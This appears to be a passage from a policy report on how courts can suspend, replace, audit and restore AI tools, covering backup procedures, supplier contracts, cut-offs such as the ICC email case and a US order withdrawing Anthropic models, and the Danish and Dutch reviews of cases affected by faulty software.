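Switching off an AI tool is much easier if the case system can work without it. The court should save the original audio and documents outside the tool, keep AI output in separate, labelled fields, and record the time of each filing before the tool checks it. Clerks also need a way to enter a transcript or translation by hand on the same screen. Adding these features later costs much more than specifying them when the court buys the system.

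An outage in the American bankruptcy courts shows how much can depend on one supplier. In October 2026, a cyberattack on the contractor BAE Systems disabled the centre that produces and sends notices for every federal bankruptcy court, as Greig (2026) reported in *Federal bankruptcy courts dealing with outages after contractor cyberattack*. Electronic and paper notices both stopped, according to DysruptionHub's *Cyber incident halts U.S. bankruptcy court notices nationwide* (2026). Paper was no fallback because it depended on the same centre. The courts kept accepting filings and offered ways to seek relief from deadlines, but creditors who had received no notice may not have known they had a deadline.

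A court should check whether its fallbacks could fail for the same reason as the tools they replace. If the backup for a translation tool is another product built on the same model, one fault can disable both.

### The fallback

Regulation 42 of the Supreme Court of India's draft requires every High Court to maintain a protocol for the failure, malfunction or unavailability of an AI tool. The protocol must keep essential court processes going "through manual or alternative means", and the court must test it periodically. When a tool fails or is suspended, the AI Secretariat activates the protocol and notifies the AI Committee within 24 hours.

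This goes further than the AI Act's stop function, because the provider of a tool can build a stop button but can't supply the typists a court needs once the tool is off. National Law University, Jodhpur welcomed the regulation and proposed no changes, but the draft has some gaps. It lets the Secretariat choose how often to test, with no maximum interval, and doesn't say which processes are essential. It's also unclear whether the 24-hour limit covers only the notice or also the start of the fallback, and a day is too long for a bail court to wait for a fallback.

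Regulation 42 also does not require anyone to tell the parties that an AI tool has been switched off. Regulation 43 entitles them to know when AI materially assists in a way that may affect their proceedings, so it would be reasonable to tell them when that assistance stops, especially if their hearing will be late.

The monitoring workbook in the *Judicial AI Assessment Tool for Courts* asks courts to plan safety stops. A court that ticks "yes" should write the date and timings of its last drill next to the answer.

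A court's backup plan can cover electronic filing but miss the information judges need. This apparently happened in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, after a cyberattack disabled the circuit court's filing and records systems on 26 November 2026. Hearings went ahead and people filed on paper in person, according to *'Cybersecurity incident' causes circuit court's paper-only switch* (Henderson, 2026). One lawyer expected mayhem but found "business as usual", *Cook County Courts Still Hampered by Thanksgiving Cybersecurity Incident* (Focal News, 2026) reported. Another said the judges didn't know which cases were up or what had happened in them. A daily copy of the case list and recent orders, stored separately, would have helped.

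No AI tool is known to have caused either American outage, and both outages took down systems that would normally keep running if a court switched off an AI tool. The outages are therefore better evidence about weak fallbacks than about how much disruption a switch-off causes.

### A drill

A drill can start with a call to the duty officer on an ordinary morning, reporting that the summariser has invented a fact in a custody case. The officer turns the tool off for one section of the court, and staff there work by hand for the rest of the day. Whoever is on duty takes part, because a drill with the most experienced clerks would show only what those clerks can do. An uninvolved colleague records the results. The first drill should leave out urgent cases because the fallback may fail.

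The targets below are suggestions.

| What to measure | Target | Likely cause of a poor result |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the order to the last new output | 15 minutes | A background job or a forgotten key |
| Time until every user knows | 30 minutes | An old contact list |
| Time until staff finish the first case by hand | 2 hours | Missing forms, equipment or permissions |
| Time to list every file with output from the past month | 1 working day | Incomplete logs |
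| Cases finished by hand in a day | All urgent cases | Too few trained staff |
| Serious errors in those cases | No more than the baseline | Lack of practice |

The number of cases finished by hand also shows how long the court could manage without the tool. Suppose 60 cases arrive each day and staff can finish 45. The backlog grows by 15 a day, so if the court can safely let 90 cases wait, it has six working days. That may not be enough, since a cyber incident in neighbouring DuPage County last spring disabled the online court system for more than a month, according to Focal News. After a month, or about 21 working days, the court in this example would have 315 cases waiting.

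### How the ability to switch off decays

A court can lose the ability to do work by hand through a series of decisions that each seem sensible. Suppose a court has ten typists who produce all its transcripts, and it keeps only four after buying an AI transcription tool. Those four could do 40% of the work by hand. The court then schedules 25% more hearings because transcripts arrive sooner, so the four could do only 32%. If lack of practice cuts their output by a quarter, that falls to 24%. The court could still switch the tool off, but about three-quarters of its transcripts would then go undone.

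Courts with large backlogs are the most exposed. DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab put the number of cases pending in India's district and High Courts at nearly 55 million in December 2025, and describe administrative capacity as already stretched. Such courts will use any time a tool saves to clear old cases, and will find it very hard to justify keeping some of that time in reserve.

There is little direct evidence on how quickly court staff lose these skills. The Chicago lawyer who coped well told Focal News that "we've been around long enough where we had to do paper filing". This is one remark from a law firm, but it suggests that an office whose staff had only ever filed online would have struggled. But after nearly eight years with OxRec, Dutch probation officers could still assess people without the score because they had never stopped filling in the questionnaire by hand. A tool that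 adds to a person's work probably preserves skills better than one that replaces that work.

Where a tool does replace the work, the court can have staff keep doing some of it by hand. For a court that handles 1,000 cases a month, doing 5% by hand at an extra half-hour each takes 25 more staff hours a month. Rotating the work among staff keeps more people in practice. Neighbouring courts could also share a pool of trained typists or keep freelance translators on call, although neither helps much if every court loses the same tool on the same day.

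Before cutting a staff position, the court should calculate whether the remaining staff could still handle all urgent cases by hand. It doesn't need enough people to replace every tool. If a search assistant is off for two weeks, judges can use the ordinary legal databases, and a backlog of translations for the court's website does little harm. Bail hearings can't wait, so the court needs enough trained staff to cover all of them without AI tools.

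## Contract terms and dependence on the supplier

A court that can turn off a tool in 15 minutes may still leave it running if the contract makes stopping expensive. The contract determines whether the court must keep paying while the tool is off, whether it can find out what went wrong, and whether it can take its data elsewhere. The supplier or a foreign government could also cut the court off from a tool it wants to keep.

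### How a contract can make stopping expensive

Suppose a court pays €10,000 a month for a tool that handles 1,000 cases a month. The court stops the tool for two months, and staff do the 2,000 cases by hand at an extra half-hour each. At €30 an hour, that work costs €30,000. What the stop costs the court overall depends on the contract:

| Contract | Cost of a two-month stop |
|---|---|
| No fee while the tool is off | €30,000 − €20,000 = €10,000 |
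| Minimum payment of €10,000 a month | €30,000 |
| Minimum payment, plus a penalty of €5 for each case below 800 a month | €30,000 + €8,000 = €38,000 |

Stopping use of the tool costs nearly four times as much under the third contract as under the first. The court probably thought the penalty was harmless when it signed, because it expected to use the tool for 1,000 cases a month anyway.

Supplier secrecy makes it harder for a court to justify switching off a tool. If the supplier won't reveal which model it uses or when that model changed, the court can see that errors have risen but can't show that an update caused them. Switching off the tool may also lock staff out of the court's old transcripts if they are stored in a format that only the supplier's software can open.

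### Stopping without a breach

Regulation 46(4) of the draft published by the Supreme Court of India lists 12 subjects that every contract with a private AI supplier must cover. Suspension appears only under "consequences of breach", and the list does not include a right to stop using the tool when the supplier has not breached the contract. Regulation 46(6) also allows suspension, but only if the supplier fails to report an incident or breaches another material condition.

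Many good reasons to stop a tool don't involve a breach of contract by the supplier. A new statute can make the tool's answers wrong, or the court's own monitoring can lapse. OxRec's installation errors were in the probation service's software, so a right to stop the tool only if its developers breached the contract would have been useless. Even when there is a breach, the supplier can dispute it, and the court then has to leave the tool on during the dispute or stop it at its own financial risk.

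The Indian list is a minimum, so a High Court could add the missing right. A court could also argue that it already has this right, because suppliers must comply with the regulations, and regulation 9 makes a tool's continued use depend on audit findings. Including the right in the contract would be much safer.

The EU's comparable text is the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), which public bodies can attach to a contract. The clauses are non-binding, according to Inside Privacy, and a shorter version covers other AI. Like the AI Act, they require a stop button, but they don't release the buyer from paying for a tool it has stopped. The main contract sets the payment terms, and Sanchez-Graells complains in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the accompanying commentary gives little help with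 fitting the two together. From December 2027, a court could therefore have a legal duty to suspend a tool and still owe the fee.

A court could close this gap with a clause such as "The court may suspend all or part of the service at any time by written notice, without giving reasons. Suspension is not a breach, and the court owes no fee or minimum payment for the suspended part."

Suppliers will want something in return for letting the court stop paying while the tool is suspended. If the court expects to suspend the tool for one month in every 24, this right is worth about 4% of the fee, which seems a reasonable price. A supplier that keeps servers or staff only for this court has a stronger objection, since its costs continue during a suspension. The contract could list those costs in advance and require the court to pay them unless the supplier caused the fault that led to the suspension.

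The two texts also differ on the other terms a court needs:

| Term | What it prevents | India's draft regulation 46 | EU model clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension at the court's discretion | Paying for an idle tool, or having to prove fault first | Only after a breach | A stop button, but no relief from fees |
| Logs and test results | Faults that nobody can trace | Technical documentation, but no mention of logs | Signed test reports, and logs at the end of the contract (live access is optional) |
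| Notice of updates, with a right to refuse | An untested version in live use | Approval before anyone trains a model on court data, but no rule on other updates | A new assessment after a substantial change, but no advance notice or right to refuse |
| Incident deadlines | Errors that continue after the supplier knows of them | Reports "without delay" | A reporting procedure with no deadline |
| Audit rights | Reliance on the supplier's own figures | Audit and inspection by the AI Secretariat | A yearly audit, by an independent auditor if the buyer wishes |
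| Return of data | Records that only the supplier can open | Terms on ownership and access, but no file format | Handover on request, in a common format the buyer chooses |
| Help with leaving | Keeping a bad tool because moving is too hard | Ownership of, or a permanent licence to, tools developed with court data or resources | Handover of logs and data |
| Liability | The court paying for the supplier's faults | Indemnity for harm from defects | Indemnity for claims over intellectual property, data protection and similar rights |

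### What a supplier can keep secret

Suppliers have good reasons to protect trade secrets. A competitor could copy a tool's design, and an attacker could use it to find weaknesses. But a court needs far less than the source code to monitor a tool:

| Information | Who needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version, host, settings, logs, known faults, and test results on the court's tasks | The court, throughout the contract |
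| Source code, detailed design and descriptions of the training data | An auditor bound by confidentiality, if a fault needs explaining |
| The model's weights (the numbers that training produces) | The court, only if it runs the model itself |

India's draft goes further and requires "complete technical documentation of the architecture and training data". A supplier that builds on another company's model usually can't provide this, because the model's developer doesn't share it with customers. A High Court would have to reject many products or sign a contract that it knows the supplier can't fulfil. Version names and test results would be easier to obtain and more useful for monitoring.

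The EU clauses require the supplier to keep its logs for the whole contract, but the right to see them in real time is optional. A court should choose that option, because logs that arrive only when the contract ends come too late to monitor the tool while the court is using it.

A supplier can also discourage audits by charging for them. Under the EU clauses, the buyer pays the auditor and the supplier's reasonable costs, but owes the supplier nothing if the audit shows that the supplier failed to meet its obligations. The supplier can't suspend its work over a disputed audit fee, and the buyer may publish the audit's conclusions. Courts should reject any confidentiality term that stops them from publishing error rates.

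### Updates, incidents and liability

Under the EU clauses, the supplier needs a new assessment only after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the tool's purpose. In practice the supplier decides whether a change qualifies, so it could replace the model and conclude that the tool still complies without telling anyone.

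A court could instead ask for 30 days' notice of any update, early access to test the new version, and the right to keep using the old one for six months. The seller could install urgent security fixes immediately, with notice the same day. Sometimes the seller can't keep the old version available because the model's developer has withdrawn it. The court should then be free to end the contract without a penalty.

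The contract should set a deadline in hours or days for the supplier to report incidents. If it only requires reports "without delay", a supplier could investigate a fault for two weeks and still argue that it had complied. The contract could allow 24 hours for a security breach or a fault that might affect someone's liberty, and three working days for anything else. The supplier should also have to report faults that other customers discover, since courts elsewhere may use the same version.

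Suppliers often limit their liability to a year's fees. Under such a limit, a court with a $10,000 agreement, the size of Riverside's, could recover at most $10,000. If correcting one serious error takes 30 staff hours at $50 an hour, that would pay for six corrections. The indemnity in the EU clauses probably wouldn't cover a claim by someone who stayed in custody because of a mistranslation. India's would, but it is worth little if the supplier is a small company without insurance.

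Strict liability terms can also discourage a supplier from reporting errors. A contract could reduce the supplier's liability for faults it reports promptly and increase its liability for faults it conceals.

### Getting the data back

A court changing suppliers needs to get back more than the documents it sent. For a transcription tool, it also needs the finished transcripts, the links between each passage and the audio, the glossary and the clerks' corrections. Without the corrections, it could lose the kind of improvement that the Texas filing checker gained by learning from clerks' data.

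The EU clauses cover data that the buyer provides and data that the parties create under the contract, including annotated versions. That probably includes clerks' corrections, but the court should list those corrections explicitly. It should also export 100 transcripts once a year and open them in other software, because the promised format may lack the timestamps.

India's draft gives courts ownership of tools that suppliers develop with court data or resources, or a permanent licence to them. This is useful for a program the court can run itself, but much less so for a layer of software on top of a hosted model, because the court would still not have the model. The contract should therefore also let the court keep using the old tool at the current price for some months while it moves to another.

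Technical standards may make it easier to change cloud hosts. Microsoft, for example, has promised to apply in Britain any standards it adopts under the EU's Data Act. But even with a standard for connecting clouds, a court would have to convert its glossary to use it in another translation tool.

### Bargaining power

A single court has little influence over a company with millions of customers, so it will usually have to accept the standard terms for an off-the-shelf chatbot or not buy it. If those terms don't allow logs or fixed versions, the court can still use the product for work where errors do little harm, such as drafting staff notices. The court should negotiate any changes before a pilot begins, because the supplier has less reason to make concessions once staff depend on the tool.

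Courts can get better terms by buying together. Thirty courts that each spend €50,000 a year can jointly offer a supplier €1.5 million a year and share the cost of a lawyer who understands licences for AI models. But a joint purchase can leave all 30 with the same faulty tool, and if a ministry signs the contract, it may also control whether the tool is suspended. A framework agreement reduces both problems. A judicial body negotiates the terms once, ideally with several suppliers, and each court places its own order and keeps its own right to suspend the tool.

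Even a large buyer can't get promises that the seller is unable to keep. A company such as Learned Hand, which builds on other companies' models, can notify a court of a model update only if it is notified itself. The court should ask which companies supply the models and hosting, and what those companies have promised the seller. The EU clauses require a description of the licences for third-party models, which at least shows the court what the seller doesn't control.

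India's draft may go further. Regulation 46(1) bars any "third-party service provider" from providing a service connected with a court's AI system without written approval. Read literally, this requires approval for the companies that supply the model and the hosting, as well as for the seller. That would create a lot of paperwork, but the court would know which companies it depends on.

### The International Criminal Court and Microsoft

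In February 2025, US President Donald Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. American companies may not provide services to people under these sanctions. In May, court staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address (Quell, 2025, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*). Khan moved to a Swiss email provider.

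Microsoft (2025) responded that it had been in touch with the ICC throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services", and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped Khan's account, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, an article on the news site Justice Info.

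The reports agree that Khan lost access to his account, and nothing suggests that the whole court lost access. It is still unclear who closed the account. Some later coverage, such as heise online's *International Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft*, repeats as fact that Microsoft blocked it, but the public evidence is also consistent with the court removing Khan's access after discussions with the company.

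The dispute concerned email, but similar sanctions could affect an AI tool. By December 2025 the sanctions covered 11 people at the ICC, eight of them judges. An American supplier might have to exclude one judge from a research assistant that the rest of the court uses. Companies may also withdraw more services than the law requires, because the rules are vague and violations can carry up to 20 years in prison.

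In October 2025, the ICC confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft Office with openDesk, which comes from ZenDiS, a company wholly owned by the German government, according to DW. This removes only part of the court's dependence on US suppliers, because the prosecutor's office also manages evidence with software from Relativity, a Chicago company with which the court signed a five-year, $2.5 million contract in 2022.

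### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. The government was concerned about a reported way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic considered the bypass minor.

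The order covered only foreign nationals, but the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day for Anthropic's direct customers, but those who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The models had been available for only three days when the order came, so few courts, if any, could have depended on them. Anthropic's other models kept working, and a court still using an older version would have noticed nothing. But the case shows that a hosted model can disappear without notice, and that American courts can lose access because of an order aimed at foreigners.

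Fable 5 also returned with a new safety filter, which blocks more harmless requests than before, mainly in programming, and sends them to an older model after notifying the user. A court using Fable 5 to summarise the files of a hacking case might therefore receive some answers from a model it had never approved. Courts should treat a returning model as an update and test it before using it again.

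### What a contract can do about a cut-off

Suppliers also cut off customers by choice. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after reviewing press allegations about it. Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that "we decide what products and services to offer to our customers". A contract can limit that freedom by requiring, for example, six months' notice unless the law forces an earlier stop.

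However, a contract can't make a supplier disobey its own government. Smith has promised that Microsoft would challenge any order to suspend its European cloud operations in court, Fortune reported. That promise is useful, but a lawsuit can take months, and Anthropic complied with its order the same day. The contract can still guarantee immediate notice and a refund. The court also needs an up-to-date copy of its data outside the supplier's control, because sanctions might prevent the supplier from handing over anything later.

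A data centre in the court's own country only partly solves the problem of depending on a foreign supplier. In February 2026, a British MP asked whether Britain should worry about how deeply Microsoft is embedded in its government. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft executive, replied that the company's British infrastructure is "not on wheels", according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). But Microsoft still has to obey American orders, even if its data centres stay in Britain. Insisting on local hosting also limits a court's options. Milward said that Microsoft's cloud offered about 10,000 AI services, of which 1,800 were available from Britain.

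India's draft requires "on-premise or sovereign cloud" hosting for tools that process sensitive judicial data, but it doesn't define a sovereign cloud, so it's unclear whether a foreign company's data centre in Mumbai would qualify. If the aim is to prevent cut-offs as well as leaks, the definition should depend on who can shut down the service rather than where the servers are.

### Local models, open weights and a second supplier

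A court that runs a model on its own servers has much more control. Nobody outside can change the model unnoticed, sealed files stay in the building, and the court can keep complete logs. The software must work without contacting the supplier, because a program that checks its licence online can still stop working if the supplier withdraws it. The court can test this by disconnecting the server from the internet for a day.

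Staff are the main cost when a court runs the system itself. Suppose the servers cost €50,000 a year and two engineers cost €160,000. A court with 12,000 cases a year would pay €17.50 a case, compared with €10 for the hosted tool in the earlier example. Ten such courts sharing the system and the same two engineers would pay about €2.60 a case, even if they needed three times as many servers. A small court that runs the system alone may also be less secure than it would be with a large cloud company, because two engineers can't watch for intruders day and night.

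A court needs a model's weights to run it locally. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download and run it. No developer or government can delete a copy that the court already has, although the licence may restrict its use. The court loses most of this protection if it uses the same model through someone else's service, because the host can change the model or shut it off. Published weights also let an attacker practise on an identical copy, for instance to find hidden instructions that distort a summary.

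Open-weight models tend to be somewhat less capable than the best hosted ones, though the difference may not matter for a simple task. Suppose the court's own tests show serious errors in 5% of cases with an open-weight model and 4% with a hosted one. Over a year of 12,000 cases, the open-weight model would make 120 more serious errors. If the hosted model instead became unavailable for 19 days, as Fable 5 did, staff would have to do about 630 cases by hand, which would take about 315 extra hours. In this example, the court would do better to use the hosted model and keep the open-weight one ready as a backup. A court that faces a real threat of permanent exclusion, as the ICC does, has a stronger case for using the local model every day.

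A second supplier is easier to arrange, but the court then has to pay for two contracts and test both tools. To keep the second tool ready, the court could send it 5% of its cases, which would also let it compare the two tools regularly. The suppliers should use different models and hosts, and preferably be subject to different governments. In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Sobhan (2026) reported that OpenAI was also asked to limit its newest model to vetted partners. A court outside the United States with two American suppliers might therefore lose both at once.

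## Correcting past cases and returning a tool to use

Switching a tool off protects only later cases. A mistranslated statement stays in the court record, and someone may still be serving a sentence that a judge chose after reading a wrong risk score. The court therefore has to find the decisions that relied on the faulty output and correct those it can. Denmark did this on a large scale in 2019 and 2020 because of a fault in ordinary, non-AI software, and a court with a faulty AI tool would face most of the same problems.

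### The Danish phone-data review

Danish police obtain phone company records showing which phones were in contact and which masts they used. From November 2010 a police unit converted these records into a single format, and prosecutors often used the result as evidence. *The use of historical call data records as evidence* (Lentz and Sunde, 2021) explains that a timer in the conversion program sent files out after a set period without checking that the conversion had finished. Some files therefore lacked rows, and a missing row could have recorded a call that supported an alibi. The program also misplaced some masts, usually by about 220 metres, and the phone companies' own data also contained errors.

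The police corrected the conversion fault in March 2019 but did not tell defence lawyers until June. On 18 August, after more errors emerged, the Director of Public Prosecutions barred prosecutors from using the data in trials and custody hearings for two months. Prosecutors had to postpone trials that depended on the data and release anyone they could not justify holding without it. Denmark released 32 prisoners, according to Privacy International's *Flaws in geolocation data collection jeopardise criminal proceedings in Denmark*.

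Early reports spoke of more than 10,000 affected cases, a figure that included pending and unsolved ones. The results come from Den uafhængige kontrol- og styregruppe i teledatasagen's *Afrapportering* (2021), the final report of the independent group that oversaw the review:

| What the authorities or courts examined | Number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Convictions, mostly with a prison sentence | About 5,000 | No case that prosecutors thought should reopen |
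| Serious violent crimes without a conviction | 840 by October 2020 | No new charges |
| Convicted people's own requests to reopen | 13 | 11 refused, one closed, one pending in April 2021 |

The review covered convictions of people who had denied guilt and gone to prison, according to the Danish chief prosecutor's summary, *Opsamling på tematilsyn om teledata* (Rigsadvokaten, 2021). Reviewers left out cases with confessions, suspended sentences or fines unless the convicted person asked for a check. The justice ministry ended the review there because it saw no sign of wrongful convictions and wanted the staff back on current work (Justitsministeriet, 2021).

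The result is reassuring, though police and prosecutors did the reviewing themselves. The oversight group (a judge, a law professor, two practising lawyers and a former police chief) checked about 120 of the convictions and agreed with the reviewers every time. A sample of that size can't rule out disagreement in as many as 125 of the 5,000. The group writes in its foreword that no error could have affected an outcome, yet it describes one case in which reviewers found errors that might have. The reviewers decided those errors did not meet the legal test for reopening the case.

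The group's explanation for the result, that Danish courts do not convict on phone data alone, is plausible. A court can't assume that no one was convicted on an AI translation alone, because the translation may be the only version of a witness's statement that the judge understood.

### Finding and checking the affected cases

A court should first establish which period and which versions of the tool were affected, counting from the day the fault entered the tool rather than the day somebody noticed it. The Danish authorities began with cases from 2012 and later went back to November 2010, when the conversions started. If nobody knows when a fault began, the safe starting point is the first live case in which the tool was used, including during any pilot.

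The court then uses its logs to list the affected cases. In Denmark, about 310 of the case numbers attached to data requests matched nothing in the police systems, partly because officers had mistyped them. Another 1,240 matched but lacked the information a computer needed to sort them, so police went through them by hand and found 354 cases to review. A programming error also set the cut-off at 8 October instead of 18 October, which left out 19 more cases. Norwegian police had received Danish data for some of their own cases, and they had even more trouble finding those cases because they kept no register of where they had used the data. An AI tool's log should copy the case number from the court's system so that nobody has to type it.

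With thousands of cases, the order matters. The Danish reviewers took them roughly as follows:

1. people now in custody or awaiting expulsion
2. people on conditional release or barred from entering the country
3. people who had finished their sentences
4. others who asked for a review

A court could add children in care and families facing eviction to the first group. Within each group, the Danish reviewers read the judgment before examining any data, to see whether phone records could have mattered, for example because the defendant denied being where the court placed them. Lentz and Sunde report that the data might have mattered in 38 of the first 213 convictions, so most of them didn't need a technical check. But the reviewers could not dismiss a case just because the judgment didn't mention phone data, since the missing rows might never have reached the court. The same caution applies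 when reviewing cases where a summariser may have left out arguments.

How to recheck a case depends on the tool. A risk formula gives the same answer every time, so staff can recalculate the score with the corrected formula. Rerunning a language model produces a new text instead of the one the judge read, so the reviewer has to compare the stored summary or translation with the original document.

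That requires the court to stop routine deletion at once, which it needs legal authority to do. Den uafhængige kontrol- og styregruppe i teledatasagen acknowledges that Danish prosecutors halted the deletion of phone data in June 2019, although the law required police to delete it. In 2021 the country's data protection agency criticised the National Police for breaking data protection rules and ordered them to delete data (JURIST, *Denmark data protection agency orders police to delete problematic personal data*, 2021). Even with the halt, reviewers found 24 cases with neither the raw nor the converted data, and had to judge those from the paper file.

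### Telling the people concerned

At first, Danish police districts had to tell the defence lawyer whenever the two versions of the data differed. Under later rules, the reviewers wrote to the convicted person if they found errors that might have mattered, and normally also if the data had disappeared. The letter gave the authorities' conclusion and explained how to ask for the case to be reopened. The state paid for a lawyer of the person's choice, usually for two hours.

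By late April 2021 lawyers had claimed only four such fees. Perhaps few people had a complaint, but a letter from prosecutors saying that an error made no difference also does little to encourage a challenge. Some letters had never gone out. In September 2020 the oversight group noticed that the reviewers had recorded far fewer letters to lawyers than it expected, and ordered them to recheck the cases.

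A court should write to people in custody as soon as it confirms an error in their case, without waiting for the whole review to finish. The letter should be in a language they can read and include the faulty output, the corrected version, the decision the error may have affected and the deadline for acting. Their lawyers should get a copy.

### What the Dutch authorities decided

The Dutch government is not tracing how OxRec's errors affected past advice. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid argues that nobody can reconstruct the officer's judgment behind each piece of advice. The state secretary gave the same answer when a member of parliament asked whether the government would study the consequences, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs* (2026). The ministry's letter to parliament contains no plan to notify the people officers had scored.

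The ministry has a point. A judge can cite phone data in a judgment as a reason for convicting someone, whereas a risk score influences the judge indirectly, through an officer's advice. It would be very hard to prove that a particular sentence was longer because of OxRec.

But the authorities could help people without proving that. If the service kept the facts that officers entered, it could recalculate the scores and find people whose category had been too high. A different officer could then reassess those still in custody or under restrictions, without using OxRec. That officer would decide what advice is right today, so nobody would need to know what a colleague was thinking in 2021. If 1% of the roughly 340,000 uses concerned someone still affected, reassessing those 3,400 at two hours each would take 6,800 hours, or about four people working for a year.

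A review would also find people whose scores were too low. An officer can reconsider the supervision of someone still on probation, but a court should not lengthen a final sentence because the state's own software failed.

### Obstacles to reopening a case

A court can usually correct a transcript or a clerical error without reopening the case. Changing a final judgment is much harder, because the law protects people who have relied on the judgment, including people who were acquitted. To reopen a case in Denmark, a convicted person generally needs either new information that could have led to an acquittal or a much milder charge, or special circumstances that make it very likely the court misjudged the evidence.

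Evidence that a tool was generally faulty doesn't meet that test. Most of the 13 Danish applicants pointed to the scandal without identifying an error in their own data, and none had succeeded by April 2021. With an AI tool, usually only the court or its supplier has the logs that would reveal an error in an individual case. The court should therefore hand over the stored output and the results of its recheck without waiting for a request. If the court has lost them, it seems fairer to give the benefit of the doubt to the person it may have harmed.

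Time limits are another obstacle, because someone may learn of a translation error long after the deadline for an ordinary appeal. Danish law lets a convicted person ask to reopen a case even after serving the sentence, but the rules may be stricter in other legal systems and in civil cases. Legislators could make the time limit run from when the person is notified of the error. In a civil case, the winner may by then have sold a disputed house to someone who didn't know about the error, so money may be the only workable remedy.

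### India's grievance route

Regulation 52 of the Supreme Court of India's draft lets a party who suffers harm from a prohibited use of AI apply to the court that used the tool. The party must apply "at the earliest opportunity", and the court can make whatever order it thinks fit. This would cover someone a judge kept in custody because of a banned risk score, but not someone whose statement a permitted tool mistranslated, which is probably the more likely problem.

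The draft also lets High Courts create procedures for any grievance about AI in court processes, preserves existing legal remedies (regulation 53), and lets the national Apex Body hear grievances and recommend action. But none of these gives the person with the bad translation a definite right to a decision under the regulations.

National Law University, Jodhpur proposes extending regulation 52 to harm caused by a breach of any of the regulations. It also wants complaints about a court's own tool to go to a higher court, because a court would otherwise judge its own conduct. The extension would help if, for example, nobody had verified the translation. It would still exclude a person harmed by an approved tool whose output an officer had checked with reasonable care, since nobody would have broken a rule. A right to apply after any serious error would cover that person.

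Sending every complaint to a higher court would also be slow and expensive for someone who only wants a wrong date corrected. The original court could make the corrections that nobody disputes and send the rest to the higher court.

CEPEJ holds that the state should remain liable for damage that a correction can't undo. This is sensible, because a litigant has no contract with the supplier and shouldn't have to work out whether the model, the software around it or a clerk caused the error. The state can pay the litigant and then claim under its contract with the supplier. The litigant may still have to prove that the error caused the loss.

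### Conditions for bringing a tool back

Staff will want a suspended tool back quickly because they will be doing its work by hand. The court should therefore state the conditions for the tool's return in the suspension decision, before a backlog builds up.

Before a tool returns to use, someone should be able to explain the fault and reproduce it. This may be impossible with a language model, and the court can then settle for limiting the tool to tasks where testing hasn't shown the fault. For example, if a summariser fails only on handwritten documents, the court can use it again for typed ones.

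The repaired tool then has to pass tests on the cases it previously got wrong, repeated several times each if its answers vary, and on a fresh sample that the supplier has never seen. Testing also has to cover groups whose results were right before, because a repair can make those results wrong, as a partial repair of OxRec could have done for people with short detentions.

Someone who did not build or repair the tool, and does not run it, should approve its return to use. Danish prosecutors resumed using phone data on 19 October 2019, after the consultancy Deloitte had examined the police systems. But a fault at the phone company TDC, which could shift the area of a data search by 220 metres, lasted from March 2019 until September 2020. The Director of Public Prosecutions considered that Deloitte's general warnings covered the fault, but nobody had found it specifically. The Dutch probation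 service has promised a software check of OxRec, and also plans a privacy assessment and an evaluation protocol. The ministry's letter does not require anyone outside the service to approve the restart.

The court should restart the tool on a small scale, perhaps with 100 cases a month in one courthouse, and have staff check every output for three months. If the old fault still affected 2% of cases, those 300 checks would almost certainly find it. If it affected 0.5%, they would miss it about 22% of the time, so for a rare fault the court should add cases of the kind that failed before. One confirmed recurrence should be enough to stop the tool again.

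The court should also publish what went wrong, how many cases it checked and corrected, who approved the tool's return to use, and which weaknesses remain. Danish authorities now circulate a document describing the known errors and uncertainties in phone data, and police prepare a validation report for each case that uses the data. Lawyers can then question the evidence without discovering its weaknesses themselves.

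### When to retire a tool

Retiring a tool is better than returning it to use if the court can't confine an unexplained fault, if the repaired tool still makes more serious errors than staff do, or if the tool only works by using information that the law forbids. OxRec could meet the last condition if its neighbourhood and income scores prove discriminatory and its predictions become too poor without them.

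Supervising a sound tool can also take more time than the tool saves. Suppose a small court has 100 cases a month and the tool saves half an hour on each, or 50 hours in all. If two reviewers each spend 14 minutes checking every case, they use about 47 of those hours. The court could check fewer cases, but would then take far longer to notice a fault.

Because of the suspension, Dutch officers have advised without OxRec since February 2026, so the service could compare the quality of that advice with earlier advice. If the newer advice is just as good, there is little reason to restore the score.

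After retiring a tool, the court should keep:

- the last version and its settings, or the supplier's version records if the court never held the software
- the outputs, linked to their cases
- test results, error counts, audits and incident reports
- the reasons for suspending and retiring the tool
- the list of affected cases, with the notices sent and the corrections made

A court needs the tool's outputs and technical records for as long as someone can ask to reopen a case, which in criminal matters may be decades. Keeping everything in one large archive would create a new security risk. The court can instead store each output in the sealed part of its case file, under the same retention period as the file, and keep only the technical records and an index centrally.
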